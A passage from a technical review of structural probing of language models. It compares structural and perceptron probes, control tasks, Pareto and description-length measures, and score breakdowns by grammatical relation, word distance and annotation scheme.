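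The paper also shows that a probe can keep most of its score on nonsense sentences without detecting much syntax. In the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, the middle layer had a UUAS of 38.9% on ordinary sentences and 35.9% on nonsense, so it kept 92% of its score. But the lowest layer scored 53.9% and 50.3%, so the probe found fewer correct links after CLIP had processed the sentence than before. A left-to-right chain would keep 100% of its score, because it ignores the words. The lead over a baseline on the nonsense sentences is a better sign of syntax than the size of the drop.

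Neither of the studies that used the English nonsense treebank reported DSpr, so the good results on real-word nonsense are for attachment scores, and the evidence on DSpr still comes from a single probe tested on invented words. *Derivational Probing* acknowledges that meaning may have influenced its results and suggests using Jabberwocky sentences to isolate syntax. The real-word treebanks may be a better choice, because they change the meaning of a sentence without introducing words that the language model has never seen.

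## Tests of how much of a score comes from the probe itself

A probe can find a correct link because the vectors make it easy to read off, or because the probe learned in training how words of that kind usually attach. UUAS counts the link in both cases. DSpr has the same limitation, since it uses only the predicted distances from the probe. Part of a probe's lead over baselines without syntax may therefore come from what it learned from the training trees.

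The problem remains with richer vectors. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier proof that, under a weak assumption, contextual vectors contain as much information about any linguistic property as the sentence itself. A powerful enough probe could therefore parse from the vectors just as it could from the text.

### Random heads for every word

Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which have random answers that a probe can only memorize. For head prediction, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. Each word keeps its rule in training and testing. Suppose "dog" gets the self rule, "from" the first-word rule, and "chased" the last-word rule. In "the dog chased the cat from the room", "dog" is then its own head, the head of "from" is the first "the", and the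 head of "chased" is "room".

They trained the same kinds of probe on these random heads, using the same vectors, and tested them on new sentences. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real heads minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe can't memorize the rule for a word that never occurred in training, so its highest possible accuracy on the random heads is the share of test words that did occur in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

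The vectors came from ELMo's first contextual layer and the sentences from the Penn Treebank. The neural networks in the table are small, with one or two hidden layers, and score each pair of words. Weight decay penalizes large weights.

| Probe | Real heads (%) | Random heads (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, default | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Bilinear, dropout | 90.4 | 73.7 | 16.7 |
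| Bilinear, weight decay | 91.0 | 83.1 | 7.9 |
| One-layer network, default | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| One-layer network, weight decay | 90.5 | 84.3 | 6.2 |
| Two-layer network, 50 units per layer | 92.8 | 89.8 | 3.0 |

(The paper's prose gives 16.7 as the selectivity of the default bilinear probe, but its table shows that this is the figure with dropout.)

The default bilinear probe learned 82.4% of the random heads with a single matrix. The task is fairly simple, because the matrix only has to sort words into three groups and match each group to the word's own vector, to vectors at the start of a sentence, or to vectors at the end. Frequent words also make up much of any text, so a probe can get many heads right by memorizing the rules for a few hundred of them.

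The default one-layer network scored 3.3 points higher than the default bilinear probe on real heads, but it also scored 10.6 points higher on random heads, which a probe can only memorize. With weight decay, the two probes memorized about equally well, and the bilinear probe was slightly ahead on real heads. The two-layer network kept a lead of 1.8 points over the bilinear probe with weight decay, and Hewitt and Liang suspected that a bilinear function misses some information about trees. But that network also scored 6.7 points higher on random heads, so memorization could also explain its lead.

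Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorize when there is nothing else to learn. On real heads, the same probe may rely mostly on regularities in the vectors and memorize little. Selectivity, which is accuracy on real heads minus control accuracy, therefore doesn't give the vectors' share of the score, and a selectivity of −0.7 doesn't mean that the vectors contain no syntax.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but in a control task for parts of speech it always has the same tag. The best model for such a task simply memorizes each word's tag and guesses the most frequent tag for unknown words. A control task therefore tests whether a probe can memorize single words, but not whether it can learn other things for itself, such as that an article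 usually attaches to a noun on its right.

Later researchers have sometimes read more into these results than they support. Agarwal and colleagues cite them as evidence that linear and bilinear probes are highly selective. This is fair for a linear probe of parts of speech, which had a selectivity of 26.0, but less so for the bilinear probe of heads. Neither figure covers the structural probe, which was one of the probes they used. (They also trained a control probe of their own, on word similarity.)

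### Controls for pairs of words and whole trees

The random heads in the example show why White and colleagues ruled out selectivity for whole trees. Four of the eight words are their own heads, and the other four links split the sentence into four separate pieces instead of forming one tree. UUAS requires a gold tree, and DSpr requires a distance between every two words, but no path connects "dog" and "chased". A distance probe also couldn't usefully learn the self rule, because the distance from a word to itself is always zero.

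Arps and colleagues adapted the idea to pairs of words. Their probe predicts the label of the smallest phrase that contains both words, such as a noun phrase, and their control task gives each pair of word types a random label. With RoBERTa's vectors, the probe had an accuracy of 84.4% and a selectivity of 59.9, so it got only 24.5% of the random labels right. Selectivity figures are comparable only when the control tasks are, so this one can't be compared directly with the bilinear probe's 6.6. The control task for pairs is much harder. The researchers point out that there are many more pairs of words than words, and many test pairs will never have occurred in training. Their linear classifier also adds up contributions from the two words, so it can't store a separate answer for every pair.

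*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* comes closest to a control for the structural probe, by training it on randomly generated trees. The probe is scored on the same sentences it was trained on, so the score measures memorization directly. The ordinary structural probe reached a DSpr of 0.242 on the random trees, compared with 0.843 on real trees in new sentences. The paper takes this as a sign that the probe reads real trees from the vectors and doesn't memorize them.

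The same paper also shows how hard it is to choose a probe by this kind of difference. A penalty on the number of dimensions cut the orthogonal probe from 189 dimensions to 21 for real trees, and from 399 to 20 for random ones. DSpr fell from 0.842 to 0.784 on real trees and from 0.222 to 0.163 on random trees. The difference stayed at 0.62, so it doesn't help choose between the larger and smaller probes.

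These results are limited to distance-trained probes and DSpr. The paper gives no UUAS for random trees, and it didn't test a perceptron probe.

A control task based on word types can produce trees, although White and colleagues are right about the existing control tasks. One way is to give every word type a fixed random number and link the words of each sentence in order of their numbers. If "chased" has 0.1, "from" 0.3, "the" 0.4, "cat" 0.6, "room" 0.7 and "dog" 0.9, the tree for the example sentence is the chain chased–from–the–the–the–cat–room–dog. It has the required seven links and a distance for every pair of words. A distance probe could learn the task by placing each word on a line according to its number, since the minimum spanning tree of points on a line joins each point to the next. The task also has predictable answers for new sentences made of known words, unlike a task that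 assigns each sentence a random tree.

### Accuracy against complexity

Choosing the most accurate probe rewards memorization, and Pimentel and colleagues show that choosing the simplest one is no better. They measured a linear probe's simplicity by its nuclear norm, which adds up how strongly the probe's matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. When they allowed only very simple probes, one-hot vectors gave the best results for part-of-speech tagging, dependency labeling, and dependency parsing. A one-hot vector identifies a word with a single 1 among zeros and contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, so a researcher who used only the simplest probes would conclude that one-hot vectors encode more syntax than BERT.

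Word identity is the most useful information a very simple probe can extract. On the English test data, looking up each word's most common tag in the training set gave the right part of speech 86% of the time, and a similar lookup gave the right link label 68% of the time.

Their alternative is to train many probes on the same vectors and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. The Pareto hypervolume is the area under the stepped line through the Pareto optimal probes. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1 and there are three probes: one with complexity 0.2 and accuracy 0.5, one with 0.5 and 0.7, and one with 0.6 and 0.65. The third is more complex and less accurate than the second, so it isn't Pareto optimal. The area is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.50. The hypervolume is large if even simple probes do well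 on the vectors.

For dependency parsing, they used a small parser that passes each word's vector through two neural networks, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent, and scores every pair of words. They varied the size of the networks. To measure the parser's complexity, they shuffled the heads within each training sentence, trained the parser on the result, and recorded how many of the shuffled heads it reproduced in those same sentences. They scored the parser on the real trees with UAS.

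| Language | Multilingual BERT | fastText (no context) | Random vector for each word | One-hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| English | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| Finnish | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Marathi | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Turkish | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.22 |

In English, ALBERT also had a hypervolume of 0.57 and RoBERTa 0.54. BERT's lead over fastText was 0.17 for parsing but only 0.04 for parts of speech under the same measure of complexity. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend full parsing as a probing task. The exception to BERT's lead is Marathi, where fastText was slightly ahead.

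This result from a parser-style probe is good evidence that BERT's English vectors help with parsing even after allowing for memorization. But the study compares sets of vectors, not losses, and it doesn't report UUAS or DSpr. Comparing the structural and perceptron probes would require using the same vectors for both and drawing one curve for each loss. Pimentel and colleagues also advise against reporting the hypervolume without the curves, since a single number doesn't show where they cross.

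### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure accuracy and complexity together, in bits. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both had a trained probe, each label would take $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives it. A label would therefore take few bits if the probe confidently predicted it, and many if the probe confidently predicted a different one. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so Alice must also use bits to send it.

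Their variational code charges for the probe explicitly:

$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

The prior $\alpha$ is a distribution over the probe's weights $\theta$ that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and $\beta$ is the distribution after training. The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which grows as training moves $\beta$ away from $\alpha$. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels $y_i$ given the vectors $x_i$. Their online code avoids sending the weights. Alice sends a small first batch of labels without a model, she and Bob both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to encode the next batch. They repeat this until all the labels are sent. The code is short when the probe needs few examples to learn to predict the labels from the vectors.

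They tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task and its control, using ELMo and a network with two hidden layers.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%): real / random tags | Variational code (kilobits): real / random | Online code (kilobits): real / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

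At layer 1, the accuracies on real and random tags are less than 6 points apart, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode. At layer 0, selectivity is negative, yet the real tags still have the shorter code because the probe needs a simpler rule for them. The code lengths changed little across ten sizes and depths of network, so researchers would not have to search for a selective probe.

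The best layer can depend on the measure. Selectivity is higher at layer 2 than at layer 1 (7.9 against 5.6), but the code for the real tags is shorter at layer 1. Voita and Titov did not test the control task for heads, so these results are not direct evidence about syntax trees.

Pimentel and colleagues object that description length depends on the prior. In an extreme case, if Alice and Bob agreed on a prior concentrated around the weights of an already trained parser, sending that parser would take almost no bits. More ordinary priors favour small weights, which is a problem for distance probes because doubling every entry of $B$ changes the number of bits needed to send it but leaves UUAS and DSpr unchanged. The online code needs no prior over the weights, but Alice and Bob still have to agree on the form of the probe and how to train it.

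Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, offer a partial answer using Bayesian evidence, the probability that a type of probe gives to the correct labels, averaged over all its possible weights under the prior. This probability is low for a very simple probe, which can't fit the labels, and for a very flexible one, which spreads its probability over many other labellings. For each set of vectors, they select the type of probe and the strength of the prior with the highest evidence. Across 28 tasks, random vectors never beat trained ones. The method sets the strength of the prior, but the researcher still has to choose the prior's general form and the list of probes to consider.

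Applying description length to the dispute over losses also requires deciding what Alice should send. In the eight-word example, picking one of the 262,144 possible undirected trees takes 18 bits. Sending the 28 distances separately, each a whole number from 1 to 7, takes about 79 bits, although the distances and the tree contain the same information. A code for trees would suit the perceptron probe and a code for distances would suit the structural probe, so choosing a code would raise the same problem as choosing between UUAS and DSpr.

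### What an equal number of parameters leaves open

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argued that a new loss leaves a probe just as simple, judging simplicity by the probe's parameters. Pimentel and colleagues' later discussion of complexity helps show what is right about this. They distinguish a model family's capacity (what its weights could represent) from its bias (which of those possibilities training tends to reach). With the same number of rows, the structural and perceptron probes can represent exactly the same distances, so they have the same capacity. Their losses give them different biases, and the scores depend on both capacity and bias.

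The orthogonal probe shows that a probe's bias, meaning how it is set up and trained, can affect memorization even when capacity is the same. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, a full-sized structural probe has $1024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ parameters, but its distances depend only on the symmetric matrix $B^\top B$, which has 524,800 independent entries. An orthogonal probe for one task has 1,024 more parameters, but its rotation and scaling together also have 524,800 degrees of freedom, and it can represent the same distances. On the random trees, it reached a DSpr of only 0.220, compared with 0.242 for the ordinary probe, a gap several times the variation between training runs.

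The perceptron loss might make a larger difference. Any matrix that reproduces all the distances in a set of random trees also reproduces the trees, but a matrix can reproduce the trees and still get many distances wrong. The perceptron probe's target is therefore never harder to memorize than the distances, and may be easier. It is an open question whether this makes a difference in training, and the answer affects how to interpret the 11.1-point gap in English UUAS. The two matrices in that comparison may also have differed in size.

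Limiting the number of rows reduces the probe's capacity. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* uses 64 rows, which for vectors of 1,024 numbers would leave 63,520 degrees of freedom, about an eighth of the full number. But the limit is the same for both losses, so it doesn't show which loss leads the probe to use more of its remaining freedom to memorize.

A kernel can add capacity without adding parameters. White and colleagues say that their kernels don't make the probe more complex, "at least if one treats the number of parameters as a good proxy". It is a poor proxy for the polynomial kernel, which, with 64 rows and a power of 2, measures distances as if each word had 2,144 coordinates instead of 64. These are the original 64, their squares and their products in pairs. The RBF kernel adds no new trees, because it doesn't change the order of word pairs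 by distance.

The decoder, the step that turns predictions into a tree, can also contribute to a score. Niu, Lu and colleagues (2022) re-examined a probing method with no trained parameters of its own in *Using Roark-Hollingshead Distance to Probe BERT's Syntactic Competence*. The method measures how much hiding one word changes BERT's vector for another, then builds a tree of phrases by repeatedly splitting the sentence. They evaluated it with F1, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases found. On Wall Street Journal sentences of up to ten words, the method scored 58.0 with BERT's vectors and 51.6 with random ones. Most of the score therefore came from the splitting procedure and the limited number of ways to divide a short sentence.

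Prim's algorithm adds much less to a score. It ignores word order, and with random distances it would find, on average, only 20% of the gold links in a ten-word sentence. Both probes use it in testing, so it can't favour either one there, although only the perceptron probe uses it in training.

### Random answers still depend on the vectors

Control tasks rest on the assumption that no language model can have encoded random answers, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this by running a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights. They compared a linear probe, a small neural network and a prompting method. The prompting method trains a short series of vectors, places them before the sentence, and reads the answer from GPT-2's next-token prediction.

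| Probe | Random tags, trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, random GPT-2 (%) | Real tags, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 | 38.8 |
| Neural network | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| Prompting | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 | 13.1 |

All three learned the random tags less well from the random model, so control accuracy depends on the vectors as well as on the probe. To memorize a tag for each word, a probe needs to tell the words apart, and the vectors encode that information even though they don't encode the random tags. To learn the random heads, a probe also needs the vectors to show which words come first and last.

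Hewitt and Liang's own results for heads fit this explanation. The same bilinear probe had a control accuracy of 83.0% on ELMo's first contextual layer and 78.3% on its second. They suggested that word identity is harder to extract from the second layer. Similarly, Pimentel and colleagues found that the parser memorized much less when they shuffled the words of each English sentence as well as the heads.

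The objection is most serious when researchers compare layers or language models, because a difference in selectivity may only show that one set of vectors identifies words more clearly. Comparing two probes on the same vectors is safer, but not completely safe, because the two tests can conflict. In Li and colleagues' results, prompting is the least selective method on the trained model but learns the least from the random one. Both tests indicate that the neural network learns more by itself than the linear probe does. Prompting works inside the language model, while these two probes, like the structural and perceptron probes, only read its vectors. The conflict may therefore not arise for syntactic probes, although nobody in these studies checked.

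### The missing experiment

None of these studies applied the same capacity control to both losses and both scores, though existing methods would be enough to do so. Researchers could give the structural and perceptron probes the same number of rows and the same dropout, and train both on vectors from a middle layer of multilingual BERT. They would train each probe once on the gold trees and once on a control, such as the chains of randomly numbered words, then calculate UUAS and DSpr on new sentences in all four cases. Repeating this with 8, 64 and 768 rows would show how the results change with capacity.

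It is better here to compare probes that memorize equally well than to subtract the control score from the gold score. For example, if the perceptron probe with 32 rows learned as many random links as the structural probe with 64, those would be the two to compare on gold trees. Subtracting would be a mistake because the chains have a different shape from real trees, which affects the highest possible DSpr, and because memorizing random answers isn't a fixed part of the score on real ones.

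If the perceptron probe kept a clear lead on UUAS at equal levels of memorization, Hall Maudslay and colleagues would have a much stronger case that it finds more of the links present in the vectors. If the lead vanished, as the one-layer network's did in Hewitt and Liang's results, the probe would seem more likely to have memorized the extra links. The same comparison on DSpr would test the structural probe's lead over the perceptron probe, which also hasn't been checked this way.

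Repeating the experiment on a copy of BERT with random weights would help address Li and colleagues' objection. If a probe also gained on its rival there, it would be learning more by itself, since those vectors contain no learned syntax. This control would still test only for memorized words. Researchers would also have to vary the number of training sentences, as the online code does, and see how soon each probe's lead appears, to find out whether a probe has learned general attachment patterns from the treebank.

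## Scores broken down by relation, word distance and annotation scheme

An average score doesn't show which links a probe found. A probe with a UUAS of 80% misses one gold link in five, but the misses could be spread evenly or fall mostly on the links that hold clauses together. Researchers have therefore split probe scores by word distance and by grammatical relation, and compared treebanks that follow different rules for choosing heads.

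### Short links and long links

Diego-Simón and colleagues followed up their polar probe with a 2025 study of where probes fail. They trained structural and polar probes on 11,827 sentences of English web text, using layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They checked whether the predicted trees contained each gold link in 1,869 test sentences. They then grouped the links by word distance (1 for neighbours, 2 for words with one word between them), by the depth of the head in the tree, and by surprisal.

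Accuracy fell as word distance and depth increased, but surprisal made little or no difference. At a depth of ten, the probes did about as well as distances between the untransformed vectors, so the learned matrix no longer helped. The researchers also trained a classifier to predict from these properties whether the polar probe would find a link. The classifier relied mostly on word distance and depth.

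In ordinary text, long links also tend to differ from short ones in other ways, so the researchers isolated the effect of word distance by generating 80,000 sentences from templates and looking only at the link between subject and verb. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", increases the word distance but leaves the subject and verb one link apart in the tree. A word distance of 3 lowered accuracy on this link by about 40 percentage points.

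The test sentences vary depth by nesting clauses, as in "the nurse that the pilot that the judge admires calls laughs". The innermost subject and verb, "judge" and "admires", are always adjacent, but the probes found the link between them less often when it was deeper. Within a single sentence, though, accuracy was higher for the inner subject-verb pairs than for the outer ones, which are less deep but farther apart, so word distance seems to matter more than depth.

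The polar probe also made errors on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", it tended to link "moves" to both nouns, and its wrong analyses outnumbered its correct ones. It made more mistakes when the nouns were both singular or both plural. BERT-large did somewhat better than the left-to-right models.

This kind of mistake has little effect on UUAS. The sentence has five links, and a tree that joins "moves" to "cat" instead of joining "mouse" to "cat" still contains four of them, so its UUAS is 80%. The result is also compatible with the examples in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, where subjects stayed close to their verbs despite the nouns between them, because the probe can keep the right noun close to the verb and still put the wrong one close to it as well.

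Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the lower accuracy on long links. Most links in the training sentences join neighbouring words, so the probe may learn to favour short links. The language model may also encode syntax in a form that no linear map can extract, or may not encode it fully. Their results show that the probe is at least partly responsible, because the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly with word distance than the structural probe's, although both used the same vectors.

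### Easy relations and hard relations

Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, split UUAS by grammatical relation. Their score for a relation $\lambda$, the undirected attachment score by label, is

$$\text{UASL}(\lambda) = \frac{\text{gold links labelled } \lambda \text{ that the predicted trees contain}}{\text{all gold links labelled } \lambda}$$

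UUAS is the average of the per-relation scores, weighted by the number of links in each relation. An ordinary structural probe isn't trained on relation labels, so each score measures how easily the probe finds links of a given kind, not whether it can name them.

The researchers trained probes on vectors from BERT-base, DeBERTa-v3-base, ModernBERT-base, GPT-2 and GPT-J-6B, using a version of the Penn Treebank annotated with 42 relations. The highest UUAS for each model ranged from 76.2% for ModernBERT to 81.5% for BERT-base. The table lists some of the relations, from easiest to hardest for the BERT-base probe. The third column gives the word distance within which nine in ten links of that relation fall.

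| Relation and example | Share of test links | Nine in ten span at most | BERT-base result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression (because–of) | 0.2% | 1 | Top |
| Passive auxiliary (was–stolen) | 0.9% | 2 | Top |
| Adjective (red–car) | 7.4% | 2 | Upper middle |
| Conjunction (tea–and) | 2.9% | 11 | Middle |
| Relative clause (man–called, in "the man who called") | 1.0% | 9 | Lower middle |
| Coordinated word (tea–coffee, in "tea and coffee") | 2.9% | 13 | Lower middle |
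| Parataxis (late–said, in "The train, she said, was late") | 0.2% | 17 | Bottom |
| Adverbial clause (left–rained, in "We left because it rained") | 0.8% | 17 | Bottom |

The easiest relations mostly involve a small, closed set of words in fixed patterns. Rarity doesn't explain why other relations are hard. Passive auxiliaries (435 in the test set), relative clauses (455) and adverbial clauses (372) are similarly common, but passive auxiliaries score at the top, relative clauses in the lower middle and adverbial clauses at the bottom.

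In all five models, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off, but the pattern varied by relation. For negation and copulas (such as "is" in "is honest"), accuracy fell almost linearly with the logarithm of word distance. For complement clauses, such as "he left" in "she thinks he left", it stayed nearly constant even at long distances.

Vigneaux and colleagues found that two properties of a relation predict much of its score. One is the average logarithm of its word distances. The other is the diversity of its heads, measured by a version of entropy that takes similarity into account:

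$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \sum_y Z_{xy}\,p(y)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of the relation's links whose head is the word $x$, and $Z_{xy}$ is the similarity of two words, from 0 for unrelated words to 1 for identical ones. If a relation has two equally common heads, its diversity is 1 bit when their similarity is 0, about 0.4 bits when it is 0.5, and 0 bits when it is 1.

For BERT-base, word distance and head diversity together explained 69% of the variance in scores between relations. Adding the spread of the word distances raised this to 74%, and across the five models the three properties explained 61% to 75%. For BERT-base, doubling a relation's typical word distance was associated with a score about 17 points lower, and one more bit of head diversity with a score 8 points lower, with the other properties held constant. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect.

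The researchers attribute the effect of head diversity to a limit on the model's abstraction. If a model represented "adverbial clause of" as an abstract relation, it shouldn't matter much which verbs the clauses attach to. They conjecture that the attention mechanism connects dependents to heads less easily when the heads' vectors point in many different directions. But the probe may also need more examples to learn a relation with varied heads, and the regression can't separate these explanations. Training probes on more sentences might, because it should reduce an effect caused by too few examples but not one caused by the language model.

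### The model trained on shuffled sentences

Vigneaux and colleagues used the version of RoBERTa trained on shuffled sentences as a control. For this model, the three properties explained only 20% of the variance, and the effect of average word distance almost vanished. The researchers conclude that the patterns are not artifacts of the treebank or the scoring method.

That conclusion seems right, but the check can't show much more. The shuffled model's highest UUAS was 9.3%, about what a random tree would score on 20-word sentences and far below the 48.9% that Hewitt and Manning reported for linking each word to the next. Because the probe finds hardly any links, there is little variation to explain. The shuffled model also lacks both word order and syntax, so comparing it with BERT can't show which of these makes some relations easy.

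Fixed expressions and passive auxiliaries were among the easiest relations for BERT but among the hardest for the shuffled model. Vigneaux and colleagues suggest that BERT may recognize such links as common word sequences. If so, part of a high UUAS reflects familiar phrases rather than anything like a parse.

### How the breakdowns affect the two metrics

Most of a UUAS score comes from short, easy links. In the Penn Treebank test set, 59% of the links belong to relations in which nine in ten links span at most four words. Adverbial clauses, complement clauses, relative clauses and parataxis make up only 4% of the links. A probe that found every link except these would still have a UUAS of 96%.

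The weighting also makes improvements on hard relations difficult to see. If a probe's accuracy on adverbial clauses rose from 20% to 80%, its UUAS would rise by less than half a point. Raising its accuracy on articles and other determiners by 5 points would have the same effect, because the test set has 4,548 of those links. The first improvement would arguably matter much more to someone asking whether a language model represents the structure of complex sentences.

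Averaging all the relations equally would not be a good substitute for UUAS, because some relations are so rare that their scores are mostly noise. The test set has only 23 indirect objects, for example, so a single link changes their score by more than 4 points. It would be better to report UUAS alongside separate scores for a few large groups of relations, or for short and long links.

DSpr gives more weight to the links between clauses, because every path from one clause to the other runs through them. If a probe places two clauses too close together, it gets the distance wrong for every pair with one word in each. These pairs may keep their order relative to one another, but they rank too low among the other pairs, which lowers DSpr. DSpr can therefore be more sensitive than UUAS to mistakes about how clauses fit together.

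This doesn't make DSpr a test of clause links, because only one of those pairs is a link and a probe can put many of the others in roughly the right order by using word position. DSpr is also harder to break down, because unlinked pairs have no grammatical relation and pairs with the same tree distance have no gold order to correlate with. Researchers could instead report the average error at each tree distance, or how often a probe ranks pairs five links apart above pairs two links apart, but none of these studies does either.

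The breakdowns also don't settle the dispute between structural and parser-style probes, because they come almost entirely from probes trained on the distances between all pairs of words. Hall Maudslay and colleagues compared the perceptron and structural probes only on whole-treebank averages, so we don't know which links account for the 11.1-point gap in English. If their treebank had proportions similar to the Penn Treebank's, clause links would be too rare to explain the gap, and most of it must have come from more common relations.

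It is hard to guess how the perceptron probe's accuracy would change with word distance. Its loss depends only on links, most of which are short, so it might favour short links even more strongly. But it doesn't have to fit the distances between unlinked words, which could help it get a few long links right. Splitting the two probes' existing predictions by relation and word distance would answer this without any new training.

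### Which tree counts as correct

A probe can also lose points because its trees follow a different convention from the treebank's. In the 13-language study by Kulmizev and colleagues, structural probes did better on Universal Dependencies (UD) than on the surface-syntactic version (SUD), in which words like "from" and "has" are heads. To get directed trees, the researchers allowed links only from a shallower word to a deeper one and chose the tree with the lowest total distance. UAS was 3 points higher on UD than on SUD at BERT's seventh layer, and 4 points higher with a weighted average of all the layers.

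When the results were split by part of speech, UD's advantage was greatest for function words, including prepositions and auxiliaries. This is partly expected. In "from the room", UD attaches "from" to "room", only two words later, whereas SUD attaches it to whatever the whole phrase modifies, which may be far away or ambiguous. But the same ambiguity arises in UD when attaching "room", and the UD scores for nouns were no lower than the SUD scores, so the difficulty hadn't simply moved from prepositions to nouns.

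Tree height was a better predictor of UD's advantage in UAS. The average height was 4.20 links in UD and 5.91 in SUD. In Japanese it rose from 4.40 to 8.18, and in Korean only from 3.86 to 4.07. Across the 13 languages, the increase in height had a correlation of 0.82 with the advantage. Word distance can't explain the advantage, because links were slightly longer on average in UD (3.14 words, compared with 3.00 in SUD).

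Height may not be the cause. Languages with many prepositions or postpositions tend to have much taller trees in SUD, so the correlation may partly reflect how these words attach. Height could also affect the depth probe more than the distance probe, since a taller tree has more levels to tell apart.

These results are relevant to Hewitt and Manning's argument that distances are less sensitive to arbitrary choices of head, such as whether a preposition heads its phrase or an auxiliary heads its clause.

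The example sentence that Kulmizev and colleagues use to compare the two schemes, "the dog has chased the cat from the room", involves both of these choices. SUD makes "has" the root and attaches both "dog" and "chased" to it. It also puts "from" between "chased" and "room". Scoring a perfect SUD tree against the UD one gives the following results:

| Score | Agreement between the two trees |
|---|---|
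| UAS | 44% (4 of 9 heads) |
| UUAS | 75% (6 of 8 links) |
| Pooled distance correlation | 0.77 |
| Exact tree distances | 33% (12 of 36 pairs) |

Ignoring direction raises the score from 44% to 75%. Using distances instead of undirected links has no obvious further benefit. The correlation of 0.77 can't be compared directly with a percentage, but it is well below 1, and two thirds of the distances have changed. One sentence isn't enough to draw a conclusion, and long sentences may behave differently.

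The 13-language study can't settle it either, because its overall scores also depend on direction. A more direct test could start without a language model. Researchers could compare the UD and SUD versions of each treebank using UUAS and DSpr to see how much each score drops when only the annotation convention changes. They could then train structural and perceptron probes on both versions to see which probe's scores change more.

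### Reading the distance between two chosen words

Researchers sometimes study particular pairs of words instead of the whole tree. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* uses structural probes to measure the distance between chosen words in 1,000 sets of three questions. In all 13 models, the embedded subject and verb were closest together in questions like "What did she think he ate?", farther apart in "What did she see him eat?" and farthest apart in "What did she expect him to eat?". According to an automatic parser, the tree distance between the two words was the same across all three questions in 98.8% of the sets.

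Word distance could explain part of this. In "him to eat", "to" separates the subject from the verb, and the other breakdowns suggest that a probe would then place them farther apart. But word distance can't explain why "he" and "ate" are closer than "him" and "eat", since both pairs are neighbours.

The main verb might also matter, since "think" and "expect" mean different things, so the researchers compared "What did she expect he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". The subject and verb were again farther apart in the second question at most layers of every model.

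A further test changed the model's internal vectors but not the words. The researchers ran a model on a question with a verb like "expect", but replaced its vector for that verb with the one from a matching question with a verb like "think". They also made the opposite swap. In 10 of the 13 models, the distance between the embedded subject and verb changed in the predicted direction for both swaps. Swapping two verbs of the same type generally had a smaller effect, with no consistent direction. This is fairly strong evidence that the difference isn't just due to the word "to" or the form of the embedded verb, at least in those ten models.

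The paper proposes an explanation from phase theory, in which the grammar builds a sentence in stages and completes certain parts, called phases, as units. "He ate" would form a phase, but "him to eat" would not. The theory doesn't predict that words in the same phase have similar vectors, so the paper has to add that assumption. The paper presents the theory as only one possible explanation.

UUAS would be the wrong check on this use of a probe. Even at their best layers, the probes missed at least about a third of the links, but this doesn't invalidate the comparison, because it uses the same probe on the same kind of word pair in every condition. A higher UUAS wouldn't make the comparison more trustworthy either, because a probe can find the right link in all three questions whether or not the link's length changes.

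A perfect fit to the tree distances would hide the effect. The structural probe is trained to predict a distance of 1 for this pair in every condition, so the differences between conditions are errors that training failed to remove. The controls and the agreement across layers and models are therefore more relevant than either overall score. A perceptron probe with a higher UUAS might still measure distance less well, because its loss doesn't train it to predict equal distances for pairs that are equally far apart in the tree.

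## Whether probe scores predict parsing accuracy and grammatical judgement

UUAS, DSpr and their variants all compare a probe's output with a treebank. Another way to judge a score is to check whether it predicts anything outside the probe. If language models with a higher UUAS also made better parsers, or were better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, UUAS would be useful despite its flaws. Researchers have tested attachment scores in both ways and found that they predict parsing accuracy well but grammatical judgement poorly. None of these studies tested DSpr as a predictor.

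### Two linear probes that produce directed trees

Researchers need directed trees to compare a probe with a full parser. Kulmizev and colleagues' 2020 method produces them by combining a distance probe with a depth probe and allowing links only from a shallower word to a deeper one. These trees have no labels.

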